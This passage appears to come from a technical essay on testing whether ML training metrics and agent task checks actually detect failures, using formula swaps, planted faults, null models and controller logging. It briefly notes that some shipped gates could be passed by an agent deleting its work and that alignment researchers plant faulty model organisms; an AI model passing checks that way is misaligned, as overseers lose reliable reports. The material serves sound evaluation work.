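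A developer can test a metric by replacing one part of the calculation with something absurd and checking whether the result changes. If it doesn't, the result doesn't depend on that part. A random reference model would reveal this problem for K1 in the loss, random rewards would reveal it for the KL formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, and an enormous learning rate would reveal it for the clip rate with one update per batch.

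Every ingredient is worth swapping, including the ones that look safe. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi (2002) checked a design for a floating-point multiplier against the specification that valid inputs lead to a valid output. An older method, which replaced only one part of each specification, revealed no problem. Purandare and Somenzi made 24 replacements, and the specification still passed after 20 of them. When they investigated these passes, they found that the model's environment never set one of the multiplier's inputs and that an overflow could corrupt the exponent of the result. They also found that the output was valid whatever the inputs were, so the specification could have been stronger. The thorough check added very little to the running time.

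Some vacuous passes are harmless. In another example, the pass only meant that the requirement could be written in a shorter form. Similarly, a developer who applied the formula test to GRPO's average advantage would find that it is always zero, which is harmless because nobody relies on it.

Vacuity usually concerns one specification and one system, but *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* studies specifications that every system satisfies vacuously. It shows that these are exactly the specifications that engineers can mutate into a simpler, equivalent one. A metric computed only from settings is the extreme case among metrics, because the developer could replace it with a number calculated in advance.

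### Planting a failure

Even if a metric's formula contains the model's parameters, its reading may change too little to be useful. A developer can check for this by introducing a known fault and seeing whether the reading changes. Software engineers check their tests this way, which they call *mutation testing*. They make copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small deliberate error such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and count how many mutants the tests detect. Alignment researchers likewise train deliberately faulty models, often called model organisms, to test their detection methods. The canary audits of private training use the same approach.

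For a training metric, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the behavior that the metric should track and the smallest change in it that would matter.
2. Train several healthy runs with different random seeds, and several in which that behavior is deliberately bad. Leave the metric's settings alone.
3. Measure the reading with the complete system running, including any controllers, filters and reference resets.
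4. Divide the shift in the reading by its run-to-run spread.

It matters to test the complete system because a metric can respond to a failure in isolation but not when other components are running. For example, token entropy would respond to a collapsed language model measured on its own, but would stay at its target in a run where a controller corrects every deviation.

The fault to introduce depends on the metric. With an image generator, the developer could reward a single style until the pictures look alike. With an agent, the developer could swap prompts between tasks during training, so that reasoning about the prompt no longer helps. To test a KL penalty, the developer could take a model that has already drifted and train it with the penalty alone, which should bring it back toward the reference model. Tang and Munos ran a test of this kind in a small simulation, and the KL rose when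 the K1 estimator was used in the loss.

The result of the last step is the metric's sensitivity to that fault,

$$S = \frac{|\bar M_{\text{faulty}} - \bar M_{\text{healthy}}|}{s},$$

where $\bar M$ is the average reading of each group and $s$ is the standard deviation between runs of the same kind. JCGM's sensitivity divides by the change in the quantity measured, whereas $S$ divides by noise. It therefore depends on how large a fault the developer plants.

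Suppose three healthy image generators have Vendi scores of 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3, and three with a planted collapse have scores of 2.6, 2.8 and 3.0. The averages differ by 2.3 and the spread within each group is 0.2, so $S = 2.3/0.2 = 11.5$. A collapse a tenth as large might shift the average by 0.23, which gives an $S$ of 1.15.

To detect a shift 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, each group needs about

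$$n \approx \frac{16}{S^2}$$

runs. That is 64 runs for $S = 0.5$, 16 for $S = 1$ and 4 for $S = 2$. The last two figures are slightly too low, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. An ordinary t-test needs 17 and 6. The milder collapse above would take about a dozen runs per group, and the severe one only two or three.

The absence of a shift is harder to interpret. If two groups of three runs have the same average, the 95% confidence interval for $S$ still reaches about 2.3, so the metric may be reasonably sensitive. An exactly fixed reading is easier to recognize. The per-step entropy of an image generator would be identical in all six runs, so the shift and the spread would both be zero and $S$ would be 0/0. A developer who sees six identical readings should check the metric's formula.

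For example, Chanin's threshold for a reliable difference on the standard one-latent probing test is 0.035. If "reliable" means 95% confidence, the spread is about 0.013, so the gap of 0.03 between trained and partly frozen autoencoders has an $S$ of about 2.4. Establishing that gap takes about four runs per group. More may be needed, because Chanin scored one autoencoder repeatedly, so the spread leaves out differences between training runs.

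The way the developer plants and labels the faults also affects the result. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested *gates*, programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task. An automatic check ensured that the code generating the faults could not use a gate. For faults that are hard to generate mechanically, they used five AI models, which were given only the stated purpose of each task. They labeled each altered result as broken based on the alteration, before running any gate on it. If they had instead discarded the faults that no gate detected, assuming they made no real difference, the measured error rate could have fallen to zero for any gate.

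Forty-seven defective gates were found in code that had already passed review and shipped. Many forms of this defect are vacuous passes. For example, a gate may accept a result because the thing it should examine is missing, so an agent can pass by deleting its work. Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations but accepted one. It built its search pattern from the same list of references that it used to validate citations, so it never examined citations to any series of law reports outside that list.

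### Comparing with a null model

To test a metric with a null model, the developer decides which learning the metric should depend on, removes that learning and as little else as possible, and takes the reading again. This differs from planting a fault, which damages something instead of removing it. The formula for $S$ is the same, with the null models as the second group.

The saliency-map study by Adebayo and colleagues used two kinds of null model. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or one layer at a time. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so an explanation of how images relate to their labels should differ from the one for a network trained on the true labels.

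Maps based on plain gradients changed under both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which highlights broader regions. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it traces a decision back to the pixels, gave almost the same map no matter how much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM, did too.

The result for some other methods depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated Gradients scales the gradient by the input, and its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network. A rank correlation that ignored the signs of the values also stayed high, but one that included them fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A developer should choose the method of comparison before looking at the null model's results, and it should be the one people will use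 in practice, because a change that only a correlation can detect is little help to people who judge the maps by eye.

A method can fail such a test and still work. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. On an image of one digit against a black background, trained and random networks can produce similar maps because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, so that a good map had something to leave out. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed on these images. The test needs a task on which a working metric would give different results for the trained model and the null.

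A known chance level makes it easier to compare a metric with a baseline. The retrieval accuracy that Wang and colleagues use for agents has one, so its scores can be compared with chance even without training a null model.

Testing the other end of the scale can also reveal a faulty metric. Researchers who test image classifiers against deliberate attacks usually limit how much an attack may change the pixels. If they remove the limit, the attack should always succeed, since it could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. An attack that still fails is faulty, and its failures at small limits are not evidence that the classifier is robust.

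The compute needed to run baselines varies widely. A language model with random weights needs no training, but comparing autoencoder scores still requires training an autoencoder on its activations. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, three baselines with three seeds each would take about 108 hours. This is modest compared with the compute needed to train a language model, and researchers could then report the baselines' scores next to the trained autoencoder's.

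### Disturbing the controller on purpose

Where software holds a reading at a target, the developer lists everything that adjusts automatically, such as a penalty coefficient, a sampling temperature, a cap, a filter or a rule that resets the reference. The log should include each one's current value and how close it is to its limit. A short trial with a known disturbance, such as doubling the reward for one kind of answer, then shows whether the log is informative. The reading may return to its target, but the adjustments holding it there should settle at a new level.

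Operators of chemical plants have the same difficulty when a valve begins to stick or a heat exchanger slowly clogs. The controller compensates, and the temperature stays normal until the valve can open no further. One way to catch a small, lasting change is to add up deviations over time, a method called a *cumulative sum* or CUSUM. For the weight adjustment $\alpha$ in EntroPIC, the entropy controller described earlier, it could look like this:

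$$C_t = \max\big(0,\ C_{t-1} + (\alpha_0 - \alpha_t) - k\big),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the usual effort and $k$ is an allowance for noise.

With $\alpha_0 = -0.05$, $k = 0.025$ and an alarm at 0.25, each step in normal operation subtracts 0.025 on average, so the sum stays near zero. If the push on entropy doubles, $\alpha$ settles at −0.10 and each step adds 0.025, so the alarm goes off after about 10 steps. With a step-to-step spread of 0.05, a single value of −0.10 would not look unusual.

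These numbers are only an illustration. EntroPIC's $\alpha$ includes a sum of past errors, so it drifts slowly even in a healthy run, and the test would raise more false alarms than it would if the noise were independent. Developers can use a few healthy trials to set the allowance and the alarm level.

### Keeping an outside reference

The other tests check for problems the developer already suspects. Comparing the model with a frozen reference can also reveal unexpected ones, but only during training. Before the run, the developer saves a copy of the original model, a fixed set of prompts and a sample of the original outputs. At each checkpoint, the program computes the KL divergence from the saved copy and at least one output measure that training does not use.

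The test needs little storage or compute. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and 500 new answers per checkpoint are about an eighth of one 4,096-answer training batch in SCOPE-RL.

A second measure is useful only if it doesn't depend on whatever fixes the first one's reading. Comparing finished pictures meets this condition for the per-step entropy of an image generator, as does retrieval accuracy for the token entropy of the agents that Wang and colleagues studied. With eight prompts and 16 texts for each, scoring every text under every prompt takes 1,024 calculations, including 128 that ordinary training already needs.

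A check can have a strict criterion and still not be independent, because its subject supplied the value being checked. Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a check *self-attestation*. In their own software, auditors found a record of which gate had run that was based on the gate's own report. A stricter criterion would not have fixed this, because the check needed a value that the gate could not influence.

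If the two measures disagree, the developer still has to find out which one is wrong. When the picture score falls while per-step entropy stays level, the picture score could in principle be at fault. The developer can often settle this quickly with the formula test, and reading a sample of outputs is a good idea in any case.

### Which test would have caught which case

In the table, "before" means a calculation or short trial could have exposed the problem before the main run. "During" means the test would have exposed it only while the metric was in use. A dash means there was no controller to log.

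| Case | Formula | Planted failure | Null model | Controller's effort | Outside reference or second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step entropy of image generators | Before | Before | Before | – | During |
| Token entropy under a controller | No | Before | Before | During | During |
| Token entropy during template collapse | No | Before | Before | – | During |
| K1 penalty in the loss | Before | Before | No | – | No |
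| KL after reference resets | No | Before | No | During, if drift triggers the resets | During |
| KL formula for best-of-$n$ | Before | Before | Before | – | During |
| Probability ratio with one update per batch | Before | Before | Before | – | During |
| Calculated privacy budget | Before | Before | Before | – | During |
| L0 of a TopK autoencoder | Before | Before | Before | – | During |
| Interpretability score of an autoencoder | No | Before | Before | – | During |

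The formula test would have caught six of the ten cases with very little work. It fails for the other four because their formulas contain the model. To catch a controlled reading, the developer would have to include the controller in the algebra, and to catch a moving reference, they would have to follow the calculation through several resets.

K1 in the loss is the only case that a second measure would have missed. The KL reading was correct, so a second measure of drift would have agreed with it. A null model would also have missed the problem, for the same reason. The effect of the penalty needed its own test, because a metric can be accurate whether or not the penalty works.

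Whether the calculated privacy budget passes the formula test hardly matters, because everyone who uses differential privacy knows that $\varepsilon$ comes from settings. The canary revealed that a particular program added too little noise, and the check on gradient size that Tramèr and colleagues recommend would have revealed it too, but the algebra would not have. The table counts the null model as a success only in the sense that a model that learned nothing would have the same $\varepsilon$.

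The column for planted failures is full because we now know which faults to plant, such as the pictures becoming more alike or the agent no longer using its prompt. In most of these cases, including the best-of-$n$ formula, researchers found the problem after other people had relied on the metric.

### Faults that nobody thought to plant

Mutation testing provides some evidence of how well planted faults substitute for real ones. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 real faults from five open-source programs and generated 230,000 mutants, which are copies of a program with a planted fault. For each real fault, they compared test suites with and without a test that exposed it, and checked whether that test also detected mutants the other tests had missed.

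In the study, 73% of the real faults had counterparts among the mutants. Another 10% would have required new or stronger kinds of mutant. The remaining 17% had no counterpart, which the study describes as an inherent limit of the method. Software faults are also easier to imitate than training failures, because a single changed symbol is often a realistic programming mistake.

Planted faults match real bugs less closely in neural networks. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared planted faults with 86 real bugs. They trained each version several times because a network's mistakes vary between training runs. Their first measure, *coupling strength*, is the probability that an input exposing the planted fault also exposes the real bug. Their second divides the number of inputs that expose both by the number that expose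 at least one.

Suppose 20 inputs expose a planted fault, 50 expose the real bug, and 10 expose both. The coupling strength is 10/20, or 0.5, and the overlap is 10/60, or 0.17. In the study, most kinds of fault planted before training had similar values, with a median coupling strength between 0.5 and 0.6 and a median overlap between 0.15 and 0.25.

Faults planted in the data or the training program were more realistic than changes to the weights of a finished network, with the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 bugs. But they require retraining the network, and Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which editing finished networks was 61 or 150 times faster. For a large language model, this difference may determine which kind of fault is practical. Editing the weights is a reasonable first test, but a metric's response to such a fault is weaker evidence that it would respond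 to a natural one.

It also matters who chooses the faults. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A metric that misses a hand-planted fault may therefore be better than it looks. However, the comparison covered ordinary programs. Developers testing an AI metric could well plant the most obvious failures they can think of, which would make the metric look better than it is.

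Designers also adapt to the faults they have seen. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) studied an industrial system that showed programmers one mutant per line of code, and found that the programmers wrote stronger tests in response to mutants or in anticipation of them. Mutation testing is meant to have this effect, but the effect makes the score on familiar mutants less informative.

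Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. After they repaired their gates, none of 209 destructive faults got through, which puts the error rate below 1.8% with 95% confidence. They then tried a new family of faults on the same gates, which accepted 23.3% of them. The confidence limit was correct for the faults they had already used to find and repair the defects, but it gave little information about others. Neither family could have exposed the self-attesting record, because the planted faults all altered the agent's work, and the self-attesting record was a fault in the checking software.

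If a metric reacts to a fault with an $S$ of 10, two or three runs of each kind are enough, and more seeds of the same fault add little. A developer with a limited number of trial runs would do better to use the rest on different faults, including at least one type that the metric's designers have not seen.
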